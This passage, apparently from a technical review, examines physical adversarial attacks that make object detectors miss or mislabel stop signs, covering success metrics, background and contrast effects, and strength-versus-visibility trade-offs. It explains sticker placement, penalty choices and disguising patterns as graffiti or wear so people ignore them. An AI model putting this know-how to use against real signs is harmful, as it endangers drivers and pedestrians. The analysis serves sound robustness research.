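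In the RP2 team's tests, the classifier read the unaltered signs correctly every time, so the rule excluded nothing. In a setting like the sky recordings, it would have removed most of the frames, and the researchers would have had to report how few remained.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead define "attack gain" as the failure rate with a patch minus the failure rate without it in the same views. In the 20-view example, the model fails on the unaltered sign in 8 views and on the perturbed one in 15, so the gain is 35 percentage points. Attack gain measures how many extra failures the pattern causes over the whole approach, whereas RP2's rate measures how often the pattern causes a failure in views where the model would otherwise have succeeded. For missed detections, attack gain equals $E$ in the first table.

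Both measures need matching views, which are hard to get from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues filmed the unaltered and perturbed signs on separate drives, starting about 250 feet away and travelling at up to 20 mph, and analysed every tenth frame. Frames from separate drives don't match exactly, and the light can change between drives.

Yuan and Zhang match scenes exactly by building a 3D model of a real place from photographs and rendering it with and without the patch from identical camera positions. To check the method, they attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign. The patches fooled a classifier in 45.3% of real photographs and 46.0% of the matching renderings. Agreement was worse at longer range. In head-on views from 3 metres or more, the patches fooled the classifier in 25% of photographs and 42% of renderings. Drivers see most road signs from much farther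 than 3 metres, so this method can't yet replace a drive-by test.

### A real sign alongside

Chen and colleagues had a simpler solution for their own drive-by tests. They set up a real stop sign in a parking lot and put each printed sign beside it, so that both were in the same picture, under nearly the same light and at nearly the same distance. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph and ran Faster R-CNN on every frame.

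| Intended error | Frames | Real sign detected | Perturbed sign detected as a stop sign | Other results for the perturbed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 405 | 1 | Person in 190, nothing in 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 445 | 0 | Sports ball in 161, nothing in 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 367 | 0 | Bird in 6, nothing in 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so RP2's rule would keep all the frames. The untargeted success rate is at least 99.8% for each sign. The targeted rates are much lower, at 47% for the person and 36% for the sports ball, because the model usually detected nothing, though both outcomes are failures for a car that needs to stop.

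This is much better evidence than Lu and colleagues had that a printed pattern can keep a detector from finding a stop sign where it easily finds one without the pattern. Poor light or an awkward background could explain the result only if it affected one sign and not the one next to it.

However, the three videos together last only about 51 seconds, and each shows one approach in the same parking lot. They don't compare trees with sky as backgrounds. Chen and colleagues' patterns also left the white lettering unchanged, so we can't infer from their success whether Lu and colleagues' extreme pattern depended on the tree behind it.

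The bought sign also differed from the printed ones in having a reflective surface, which may have made it easier to detect, as the Illinois group had suspected of real signs in July 2017. *NaturalAE* (2020) addresses this by photographing an unperturbed printed stop sign in the same environment as the adversarial one. A test with both a real sign and an unperturbed print would separate the effects of the scene, the printing and the pattern.

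### Ordinary objects on new backgrounds

A sign's surroundings probably affect detection even without an adversarial pattern, because detectors learn from photographs in which objects appear in typical places and can use the rest of the picture as a clue. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) designed patches that made YOLO miss a chosen kind of object without overlapping any of those objects. Ordinary scenery, such as a tree, isn't designed to fool a detector, but the experiment shows that pixels outside an object can stop YOLO from finding it.

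In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran a controlled test of ordinary backgrounds. They took 4,952 photographs from a standard collection, replaced everything except the objects, and ran five detectors on the results, including Faster R-CNN and a recent version of YOLO. The table shows how much the number of missed objects changed on three kinds of artificial background.

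| New background | Faster R-CNN | YOLO26 | Average of five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | +43% | −3% | +13% |
| Smooth gradient | +51% | +9% | +20% |
| Blotchy noise | +67% | +11% | +32% |

These are relative changes. If a detector missed 10 objects out of 100 before, an increase of 67% would bring that to about 17.

Blotchy noise behind the sign reduced the performance of all five detectors the most. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that its broad, texture-like patterns compete with the patterns the detectors have learned. Blotchy noise roughly resembles foliage, while a solid colour roughly resembles clear sky, so this result seems to support the idea that trees behind a sign make it harder to detect.

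Yet Faster R-CNN detected the unaltered signs in the 2017 drive-by videos far more often against trees than against the sky. The results may differ because the artificial backgrounds left the objects' appearance unchanged, whereas a bright sky on a road also changes how the camera records the sign. A background that is easy for a detector in principle can therefore come with light that makes the sign hard to recognise.

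Replacing the background with a photograph of a real place had a larger effect. In pictures with a single object, misses rose by 90% to 227%, with the largest increase for Faster R-CNN. This part of the test covered 30 kinds of object, including traffic lights but not stop signs.

The researchers also measured the share of objects that still had at least one candidate box in roughly the right place, whatever its confidence score. On the backgrounds that least suited the object, that share fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. In many cases, then, the detector had proposed no box near the object, so lowering the detection threshold would not have helped.

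Lu and colleagues designed their patterns to lower the stop-sign score in the boxes that Faster R-CNN proposed. If poor contrast between the sign and the tree behind it also kept Faster R-CNN from proposing a good box, the tree had an effect that the pattern was not designed to have. Publishing the candidate boxes for the missed frames would help show whether this happened.

The detectors did best, however, on backgrounds where the object appeared about as often as chance would predict, and worse where it was unusual or very common. The same pattern appeared in unedited photographs, so clumsy editing cannot fully explain it. Roadside trees and open sky are both normal surroundings for a stop sign, so this effect should not make either especially confusing to a detector.

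### Contrast near the object

*Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) compared five models on photographs of birds grouped by contrast. All five did worst when local contrast was low, by 6 to 38 percentage points. The contrast of the whole picture had no consistent effect, as two models did worst at medium contrast, two at low and one at high. This suggests that researchers should measure the contrast where a sign meets its surroundings rather than only classify the scene as trees or sky.

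Detectors have similar problems with very different cameras and objects. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that a detector that uses heat images does considerably worse when a drone is about as warm as its surroundings. In *Why Domain Matters* (2026), poor visibility underwater lowered three detectors' scores on a standard accuracy measure by an average of 17 points, though haze and blur contributed to the drop as well as low contrast.

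An object can also be harder to detect when its background has the same texture. In *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026), a model built to find camouflaged animals could not properly separate a ghost pipefish from a rock with the same texture. In another picture, it missed the animal and picked out a striped object whose colours contrasted more strongly. A stop sign with a busy pattern might pose both problems if it stands in front of leaves with the same texture and something else in the scene has stronger colour contrast.

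Most of these comparisons have the same weakness as the one between trees and sky. The low-contrast pictures come from different places and times than the high-contrast ones, and may differ in many other ways. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) is unusually clear about this problem. Its low-light and well-lit frames came from different scenes, so it calls the comparison observational and adds a controlled test with artificial darkening. It also found that an object's size affected detection more than its brightness or speed, which is another reason to distrust a comparison between 20-inch and 30-inch signs.

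Attack experiments also often fail to isolate the effect of the background. When Eykholt and colleagues moved their poster from the laboratory to the outdoors, the share of frames in which it fooled Faster R-CNN fell from 85.9% to 40.2%, but the light and other conditions changed along with the background. Yuan and Zhang found that, as the view changed, attacks on signs in 28 real driving scenes lost their effect more quickly than attacks on objects filmed from all sides. They suggest that small signs, oblique angles and complex backgrounds were responsible, but they did not separate the effects of the three.

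### A test that crosses pattern with scene

To find out whether a pattern needs a tree, researchers would have to vary the pattern and the scene independently. The simplest version puts an ordinary printed stop sign and a perturbed one in front of the same trees, and then both against the same sky. The question is whether the attack has a larger effect in one scene than in the other:

$$D=(C_{\text{trees}}-P_{\text{trees}})-(C_{\text{sky}}-P_{\text{sky}})$$

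If trees make all signs equally hard to detect, $C$ and $P$ fall by the same amount and $D$ is zero. $D$ is also zero if the pattern works equally well everywhere. A large positive value means that the pattern has a larger effect in front of trees.

The 2017 drive-by counts give a $D$ of about 60 points for all three printed signs, using only the second sign's brighter version against trees. Patterns of such different strength are unlikely to depend on trees to the same degree. The similarity probably comes partly from the small unaltered signs that Faster R-CNN missed against the sky.

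A better test would use signs of the same size from the same printer and put each in turn on the same post. A real sign could stay beside the post throughout, as in Chen and colleagues' test, to show whether the light had changed. The researchers would randomize the order of the signs and repeat the test at several places of each kind, because results in front of one tree may not hold for others.

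A scrambled sign, made by cutting the adversarial pattern into patches and rearranging them within the red area, would be a useful addition. It would have the same colours in the same amounts, but not the arrangement designed to fool the detector. If the detector missed the scrambled sign against trees as often as the adversarial one, the colours would probably be responsible.

Each approach should count as one result, however many frames it contains. Suppose the share of frames in which the detector finds the sign varies between approaches with a standard deviation of 20 points. $D$ combines four averages, so with $n$ approaches for each, its standard error is

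$$\sqrt{\frac{4\times20^2}{n}}=\frac{40}{\sqrt n}$$

With 16 approaches for each combination of sign and scene, the standard error is 10 points, so the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Testing three signs in two kinds of scene would take 96 drives. The same videos could be used to test every detector, so adding more models would take little extra work.

Even so, 96 drives is a lot of work, so few studies test every combination of conditions. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested printed patches on grey, white and blue cars. The attack worked much better on the blue car, even after accounting for the detector's lower scores on that car before the attack. But the researchers could not test every combination because of costs such as aviation approval, and because they could not control the environment.

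### Asking people to find the same signs

The test should also include people, because the dispute is about whether a driver would have seen the sign. Volunteers could watch short clips from the same drives and say whether each contained a stop sign. Some clips should contain none, so that guessing produces false alarms. No volunteer should see the same place twice, since a person who has already found a sign there will know where to look.

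If the clips gave people several seconds to search, nearly everyone might find every sign, and the test would show no difference between scenes. A view of a tenth of a second, like the one Inman and Philips used to measure detection angles, would be more sensitive but less like driving. Researchers could use both, and in the longer clips they could also record how far away the sign was when each person first noticed it.

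Testing more than one kind of target against each background can show whether the background's effect depends on the target. In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (2026), a study of medical images, six people looked for two types of lesion in two types of anatomical background. Spiky lesions needed about the same contrast in both backgrounds, but round lesions needed markedly more contrast in one than in the other. A test with only spiky lesions would have suggested that the background hardly mattered. Similarly, an ordinary stop sign might be easy to find against both trees and sky, and a patterned one only against the sky.

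The researchers would calculate $D$ separately for people and for each detector. The combination of results would then point to an explanation:

| Signs the detector misses against trees | Signs people miss against trees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the adversarial sign | None | The pattern fools the detector but not people |
| Adversarial and scrambled signs | Adversarial and scrambled signs | The colours act as ordinary camouflage |
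| Adversarial and scrambled signs | None | The detector depends more on colour or contrast than people do |
| All three signs | All three signs | The place makes any stop sign hard to find |

In real tests, people and detectors would miss each sign in some proportion of approaches. A pattern could also make a sign somewhat harder for people to find and much harder for a detector. The useful figure would then be the difference between the two values of $D$.

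Researchers could test the background's effect sooner by editing existing video. In the frames where Faster R-CNN missed the extreme sign, they could replace the tree behind it with sky or plain grey, leaving the sign's own pixels unchanged. They would also need to cut out the tree and paste it back, in case the editing itself affected the detector. If Faster R-CNN then found the sign against the new background but not against the pasted-back tree, the surroundings must have contributed to the miss. Researchers could also show the edited pictures briefly to people who had never heard of the dispute, to test whether the tree hid the sign from them as well.

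## The trade-off between attack strength and visibility

Whatever is behind the sign, an attacker can usually make a pattern work in more views by making it stronger, but this also makes it easier to see. How much less often a fainter pattern succeeds depends on how much of the sign it covers and how many different views it has to work in.

### Strength as a margin

A classifier gives an image the label with the highest score. Suppose that "stop sign" normally leads the attacker's label by $b$ points, and that a pattern of strength $a$ moves the scores by $ka$ points in the attacker's favour. Light, distance and angle then shift the result by $u$, a different amount in each view. The attacker's margin is

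$$m=ka-b+u$$

The attack works in every view where $m$ is positive. If the goal is to hide a stop sign from a detector, $b$ is how far the stop-sign score normally lies above the detection threshold.

A pattern that only just fools the model in an average view has no margin, so it fails in about half of all views. A stronger pattern fails only when the view shifts the scores back toward the correct sign by more than the pattern's average margin. Yuan and Zhang point out that a printed patch is fixed once it is in place. An attacker can't strengthen it on a dull day, so it needs enough margin when it is printed.

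The penalty weight sets this margin, because the computer stops strengthening the pattern once more strength would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. In an invented example, $b$ is 4, $k$ is 1, and $u$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A common loss, calculated here for the average view, is $\log(1+e^{-(a-4)})$, and the penalty is $\lambda a^2$.

| Weight λ | Resulting strength | Average margin | Views in which the attack works |
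|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.0099 | 6 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.0011 | 8 | 4 | 98% |

Going from 50% to 98% takes twice the strength, but it requires a penalty weight less than one-fiftieth as large. Once the model is confident in the wrong answer, the loss is close to zero and a stronger pattern can barely reduce it, so even a small penalty stops the pattern from growing.

The choice of loss can limit the margin too. Shrestha and colleagues optimized their decals with a loss that stops counting a pixel once the model's vehicle score there falls below a set limit. This focuses the optimization on pixels that the model still labels as vehicle, but the margin then also depends on how low the attacker sets the limit.

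### Fifteen views at two strengths

Chen and colleagues tested a strong and a faint version of each of their three stop signs indoors. In their formula, a smaller $c$ gives a stronger pattern. They photographed every sign from the same 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre, and ran Faster R-CNN on the photographs.

| Intended error | $c$, strong and faint | Intended error achieved, strong | Intended error achieved, faint | Any error, strong | Any error, faint |
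|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.005 and 0.01 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Sports ball | 0.002 and 0.005 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Any | 0.002 and 0.005 | – | – | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Doubling the weight removed nearly all of the person sign's effect, while a larger increase weakened the other two signs less. At the same weight of 0.005, the detector made some error in 93% of views for the person sign but only 53% for the other two. Part of the reason is that some errors are harder to cause. Chen and colleagues noticed, for example, that the detector recognised kites at small sizes but not trucks, so a sign meant to pass for a truck would fail at a distance however strong its pattern.

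At 15 and 20 feet, the faint person sign came close to working even in the views where Faster R-CNN still found a stop sign. The model's confidence score in those views was between 33% and 52%, not far above the 30% threshold, so the pattern was still affecting the model, but not enough to hide the sign. From 25 to 40 feet, the score was 94% or 95%.

The results therefore also depend on the threshold. Hiding a sign is harder at 30% than at the software's default of 50%, but causing the intended error is easier, because a weak "person" detection also counts. Four of the strong sign's 13 person detections scored between 41% and 49%, so its targeted success rate would have been 60% instead of 87% at the default threshold. The faint sign would have caused some error in four views instead of two at the default threshold.

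A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the printer changed along with the attack strength. One sign could take over half an hour to print, so to save time the researchers used a Canon photo printer for the strong signs and an HP DesignJet for the faint ones. Poorer colours from the HP could account for some of the drop. They are unlikely to account for all of it for the person sign, which lost 11 views and gained none. The untargeted sign lost four views and gained one, so its fall from 73% to 53% could easily have come from the printer or from chance.

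Extra strength did not help at 5 feet and 60 degrees, where Faster R-CNN recognised all six signs as stop signs, the strong ones with 70% to 93% confidence. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated the distortion that steep angles cause when they computed the patterns. They tested only the strong signs on the road, and Faster R-CNN almost never detected those as stop signs.

### The same designs on one printer

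In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) reprinted other teams' signs on the same Canon printer as their own, so differences between printers did not affect the comparison. They photographed each sign with one Nikon camera from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors. An unaltered printed stop sign did not fool either of the two detectors in any position.

Their own attack tries to keep the pattern small in two ways. It solves

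$$\min_{\delta,M}\;\alpha\lVert M\delta\rVert+\beta\lVert M\rVert+\gamma\,\mathrm{RPS}(M\delta)-L$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern and $L$ is the detector's error on the correct label. The mask $M$ has a value for each point of the sign, and the pattern is multiplied by it. RP2's mask is fixed in advance, but here the computer adjusts the mask together with the pattern, so it can fade out any part that contributes little. The real-world perturbation score, RPS, compares each colour in the pattern with the nearest colour in a collection of stains, stickers and graffiti from photographs of real signs.

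The Illinois design in the table is by Lu and colleagues, whose extreme sign stood in front of the tree. Size means the L2 distance from an ordinary sign.

| Sign | Size | Success indoors | Success outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois design, weaker | 65,801 | 18% | 27% |
| Illinois design, stronger | 95,381 | 76% | 67% |
| ShapeShifter design, weaker | 53,989 | 42% | 56% |
| ShapeShifter design, stronger | 65,736 | 80% | 93% |
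| Natural AE, first sign | 35,266 | 73% | 60% |
| Natural AE, second sign | 29,362 | 58% | 80% |
| Natural AE, third sign (against YOLO) | 39,866 | 71% | 82% |

For both older designs, the stronger version outperformed the weaker one by 38 to 58 percentage points. This is better evidence for the trade-off than Chen and colleagues' own comparison, because the printer, camera and positions were the same for both versions.

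The size of the change alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds, though. The weaker Illinois sign and the stronger ShapeShifter sign were changed by almost exactly the same amount, yet the Illinois sign succeeded in 18% of indoor photographs and the ShapeShifter sign in 80%. An attacker can waste a large change on parts of the sign that hardly affect the detector.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) recommends comparing attacks by plotting success against visibility, rather than at a single perturbation size, and looking at the Pareto frontier, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on one measure without losing on the other. For the signs tested indoors against Faster R-CNN, the frontier runs from Natural AE's second sign (perturbation size 29,362, success rate 58%) through its first (35,266 and 73%) to the stronger ShapeShifter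 sign (65,736 and 80%). Xue and colleagues found a better trade-off than earlier teams had but did not remove it, since raising success from 73% to 80% still requires a perturbation nearly twice as large.

Natural AE's second sign, the smallest, did much worse indoors than outdoors. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the dimmer light, which kept the camera from capturing the sign's tiny changes. Their first sign did better indoors, which they attribute to the narrow range of lighting they simulated when designing it.

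Some of the test conditions made the attack easier. The signs were on A3 paper, so they were at most 30 cm wide, and the farthest position, 5 metres, corresponds to about 13 metres from a full-sized sign. The team set YOLO's threshold at 40%, which makes a sign easier to hide than YOLOv2's default of 25% does. The evidence that the signs look natural is the L2 distance itself, which doesn't account for texture or for how people judge colours.

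### A faint poster and bold stickers

In the RP2 laboratory tests, the faintest design on a stop sign was also one of the two most successful, which seems to contradict the trade-off. Eykholt and colleagues tested four designs on the classifier that distinguishes 17 kinds of US sign, again from 15 positions.

| Design | Intended error in the laboratory | Intended error from a moving car |
|---|---|---|
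| Subtle pattern over the whole face of a stop sign | 100% | 100% |
| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | 73% | – |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | 67% | – |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | 100% | 84.8% |

The poster and the abstract-art stickers both succeeded in every laboratory view. "Speed Limit 45" led the next label by at least 39 percentage points with the poster, but by as little as 6 points with the stickers. The stickers' lead could therefore shrink less before the attack failed once the car was moving, which fits their lower success rate on the road.

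The stickers' success also depended on how the photographs were cropped. The researchers had first cropped each sign by hand to match the pictures used in the design. When they later cropped more randomly, the abstract-art stickers' average targeted success rate fell to 70%, although the classifier still misclassified the sign 90% of the time. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a similar set of stickers succeeded in 80% of laboratory views and 87.5% of frames from a moving car.

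The team made the faded arrow attack less visible by changing only the arrow on a right-turn warning sign and raising $\lambda$ to keep the changes small. The classifier labelled the sign as a stop sign, as intended, in 11 of 15 views, but with confidence of only 13% to 52%. In the other four views it chose another wrong label. The team suggests that small changes were enough because a right-turn warning looks much like other warning signs, so the result is weak evidence of how faint a pattern on a stop sign could be.

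### Amplitude, area and range of views

A faint poster can beat bold stickers because amplitude, the size of the change at each point, is only one of the things that give an attack its strength. An attacker can also change a larger area. For small changes, the total effect on the scores is roughly

$$\Delta\approx\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$ and $g_i$ is how strongly that pixel affects the scores. If every pixel mattered equally, the effect would be proportional to area times amplitude. The table compares two invented patterns on a sign of 1,000 pixels.

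| | Pixels changed | Change to each | Pixels × change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster | 800 | 25 levels | 20,000 | 707 |
| Bold stickers | 100 | 200 levels | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The two patterns have the same effect on the model, but the poster's changes are eight times fainter. The L2 distance is also smaller for the poster, because squaring makes a few large changes count for more than many small ones.

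In practice, some pixels affect the classifier much more than others, which helps stickers because they can be placed over those pixels. To choose the locations, the RP2 team first computed a pattern for the whole sign face while penalising the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty concentrates the changes where the classifier is most vulnerable. The team then placed the stickers there and recomputed the pattern.

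An attack also has to be more visible to work over a wider range of views. The RP2 poster could be faint because the classifier always received a close crop, with the sign in roughly the same position and at the same size. It fooled the classifier by a comfortable margin on those views, but it apparently didn't work over the wider range that a detector has to handle, since the detectors in the Illinois group's October 2017 test still found the RP2 signs.

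The range of models also matters, because a pattern that is strong against one can have almost no margin against another. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the 15 photographs of their strong untargeted sign, and each detected a stop sign in at least 12. Their strong person sign transferred better to some models, one of which detected a stop sign in only one photograph. Natural AE's three signs succeeded in at most 9% of photographs when the team swapped YOLO for Faster R-CNN or vice versa.

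### Posters and stickers against detectors

Eykholt and colleagues, who developed RP2, had to cover a wider range of views to attack detectors. In their first experiments on YOLOv2, a pattern stopped working if the sign moved to a different part of the picture. They therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the optimisation.

They also replaced the distance penalty, which had produced pixelated patterns that failed at longer range. In its place they used total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern:

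$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\lvert\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}\rvert+\lvert\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}\rvert$$

This penalty favours smooth perturbations over faint ones. A solid block of 10 by 10 pixels, all shifted by 100 levels, has an L2 distance of 1,000 and a total variation of 4,000. A checkerboard of the same size, alternating between 50 levels up and 50 down, has half the L2 distance but a total variation of 20,000. The penalty therefore steers the optimisation towards the solid block, which a camera can record from farther away but people can also see from farther away.

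The team filmed one poster and one pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet from the sign. They had designed both to fool YOLOv2, so testing them on Faster R-CNN showed whether they also worked on a model they weren't designed for. The table shows how often the detectors missed the sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
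| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The poster and stickers did equally well against YOLOv2 indoors, but the poster did better outdoors or against a different detector. Its lead was largest, at 27 points, against Faster R-CNN indoors. The poster's larger area seems to have helped it tolerate these changes, though the two designs also differed in other ways. The stickers did especially badly when the sign started to leave the frame, probably because they left the picture while part of the sign was still in it. Some of the poster's pattern stayed visible as long as any of the sign did.

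These rates are hard to compare with those of Chen and colleagues. The Faster R-CNN software had a default threshold of 80%, so a stop sign that scored 75% would count as a miss. The team also gives no detection rate for an ordinary sign in the same settings, so it is unclear how many of the misses the patterns caused. At 30 feet, the sign would be about 150 pixels wide on the example camera used earlier, far wider than it would be when a driver first needs to notice it.

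Eykholt and colleagues observed that in poor light, at long range or at sharp angles, the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and the attack failed. They suggest that an attacker might then have to change the sign's apparent shape by attaching something to its edges. This would make the attack work from a wider range of views, but it would also be conspicuous.

### Perturbations of eight levels

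*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) reports the most ambitious results for small perturbations. The team capped how much any colour value could change and ran most of their tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. In each of 20 simulated scenes, they put an altered picture on a large rectangular surface and ran a version of Faster R-CNN that detects vehicles and pedestrians.

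The measure, AP50, is a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Largest change allowed, out of 255 | AP50 |
|---|---|
| None | 43.29% |
| 2 | 33.20% |
| 4 | 17.12% |
| 8 | 4.22% |
| No limit | 0% |

A limit of eight levels was therefore enough for nearly the full effect. To achieve this, the team rendered the altered picture in the simulator at every step, measured the detector's error on the result, and then calculated the next change as if rendering had simply copied the picture. When the team left rendering out of the calculation, even a pattern with no limit lowered the score only to 38.73%, so using the simulator's real output helped the attack more than removing the limit did.

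The attack could use a small perturbation partly because it only had to work in a narrow range of conditions. The formula treats the surroundings as fixed, and Xu and colleagues leave robustness to changing conditions for future work. A pattern on a real road sign has to work throughout a car's approach, whatever the light.

The patches also had a different purpose from a pattern that hides a stop sign. At eight levels, the number of missed objects rose from 306 to 436, and false detections in the background rose from 15 to 110. So the detector's score fell partly because it detected vehicles and pedestrians that did not exist.

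The team did not print these patches, but it did print six photographs for a separate test on a classifier, adjusting the patterns by printing and photographing them again in every round. With changes of up to four levels, the classifier got all six wrong, compared with three under an ordinary attack with the same limit and one on the unaltered prints. The attack worked on physical prints with a very small perturbation, but the test used one printer, one phone and almost the same camera position each time.

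Visibility also depends on the surface. The starting picture in the simulator was city art, which can mask small changes far better than plain red. On the red of a stop sign, broad stripes alternating between levels 150 and 158 would have a contrast of about 5.7%, or 19 times the threshold that Legge and Foley measured on a blank screen. Finer patterns would be harder to see, but they also disappear first with distance.

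### Who decides that a pattern is subtle

Xu and colleagues call their attack "imperceptible" and support this with pictures and a limit on pixel values. The RP2 team called its poster "subtle". In their detector paper, Eykholt and colleagues say that their patterns could pass for graffiti or "subtle lighting artifacts". None of these researchers tested their descriptions on viewers.

Teams tend to judge other people's signs more harshly than their own. Chen and colleagues judged the Illinois sign more conspicuous than theirs. Xue and colleagues then wrote that people could "easily perceive the anomalies" in Chen and colleagues' signs, and called the RP2 posters and stickers obvious and unnatural. They describe their own signs as hardly noticeable. Each team may have ranked the signs correctly, but these are the opinions of people who know where the pattern is and have a method to promote.

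Ma and colleagues ran a 121-person study of images that models mistake for signs. When images from an older attack included the word STOP, 68% of participants said the images contained a real stop sign, and the researchers concluded that people recognise a sign mainly by its text. If so, an attacker who leaves the lettering alone can use a very strong pattern before people stop recognising the sign, although they would still notice the pattern.

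### Success plotted against visibility

More recent work has started to show the whole trade-off instead of one or two points on it. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* generates damage on pictures of road signs and increases its strength in 15 steps. As the damage gets stronger, the attack success rate rises steadily and the pictures become less similar to clean signs.

The similarity measure is SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas in two pictures. SSIM measures how much a sign has changed, but not whether the change looks suspicious. A badly rusted sign can differ greatly from a new one and still look normal. The researchers set the maximum strength at the point where about 98% of attacks succeeded, rather than by asking what people would accept. The curve is for digital images, and the printed test used only a 50 speed-limit sign.

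*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* shows that changing only how each round of an attack updates the pattern can improve the trade-off between strength and visibility. The change helped all seven attacks it was tried on. The paper also recommends using several measures of visibility, because an attack can do well on one and badly on another. All its results are digital, so they don't show whether the improvement would survive printing and photography.

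*IAP* (2025) reports a result with printed patches that looks more promising for attackers. It designs patches to be hard to see, choosing their position as well as their content. The printed patches caused errors in 70% of tests on average, using five images for each of five kinds of object. But there was no more visible patch printed in the same conditions for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the low visibility reduced the attack's success. The test also did not involve a car approaching a sign.

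Other attackers avoid the trade-off by using light that people can't see. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, built a display that works in near-infrared light, which many cameras record. It relies on persistence of vision, which makes a fast-moving row of lights look like a complete picture. They report high success rates against 12 models on two kinds of road sign, at distances of up to 20 metres. The pattern can be as strong as the camera allows without becoming visible to drivers, but it needs a powered device, and a camera that filters out infrared light would not record it. Ink that has to change an ordinary colour photograph can't exploit this difference between what cameras and people detect.

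## Perturbations made to look like graffiti, art or wear

An attacker who can't make a printed pattern faint enough to escape notice can make it look like something people expect to see on a sign. The pattern can then be strong enough for the camera to record, as long as people who notice it mistake it for vandalism, weathering or a passing shadow.

A mark looks less suspicious when similar marks often appear for innocent reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one sign in 10,000 carries an attack and one in 20 has ordinary graffiti. If every attack looked like graffiti, only about one graffiti-covered sign in 500 would be an attack, so a person who ignored the graffiti would nearly always be right. Now suppose every attack is instead a speckle of odd colours that otherwise appears on one sign in 100,000. About ten in eleven speckled signs would be attacks, so even a faint speckle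 would be a good reason for suspicion.

### Graffiti-shaped masks

Eykholt and colleagues built this idea into the mask that RP2 uses to confine its changes to part of the sign. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros, and the perturbation disappears wherever the mask is zero:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,L\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

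Here $M$ is the mask, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $T_i$ fits the masked perturbation to the sign as it appears in picture $x_i$. The pictures come from $X^V$, a collection of real and simulated views. The other terms are the distance penalty, the non-printability score and the loss for the attacker's chosen label.

Eykholt and colleagues shaped their mask to resemble graffiti because most people expect graffiti and ignore it, so the perturbation could "hide in the human psyche". The mask sets where the pattern can go and the penalty limits its strength there, but the formula doesn't measure whether the result looks like graffiti. That depends entirely on the mask shape the attacker chooses.

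Their evidence that people would ignore the stickers is a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign, shown beside one of their own signs. It shows that such vandalism happens, but not how people react to it. The more successful of their two designs also looks less like ordinary graffiti, because it is made of four plain rectangles rather than words.

Many later attacks imitate other ordinary things. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 attacks and describes what each looks like. The earliest are mostly stickers and patterns over the whole sign, while later ones include scrawls, grey shadows and raindrops.

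### Blank rectangles and ordinary stickers

Some attacks don't need a computed pattern. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* used blank black or white rectangles and searched only for the best size and position. To find one position that would work on any sign, the method takes the area that a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign have in common, tries the sticker throughout that area, and keeps the position where the classifier is most confident, on average, in its wrong answers.

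The stickers ranged from 5% to 50% of the sign's size in each direction. The best single black sticker measured 40% by 50% and produced an average confidence of over 80% in the wrong labels. The best white one measured 25% by 35% and produced just over 42%.

A stop sign fills about 83% of the square around it, so the best black sticker would cover roughly a quarter of its face. That would be obvious, although the paper assumes an attacker who places "small, inconspicuous" stickers. The sticker would probably also cover some of the lettering, because the area the three signs share is near the middle. People might well take it for vandalism, but they might also find the sign harder to read.

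Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used existing colourful stickers and computed only where to put them and at what angle. Printing errors matter less because the colours don't have to be exact. They worked mainly on face recognition, then extended the method to road signs. They argue that people often see such stickers on objects and so are unlikely to be suspicious. Even up close, the sticker would look ordinary, because only its placement is adversarial.

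### Stains, snow and discoloration

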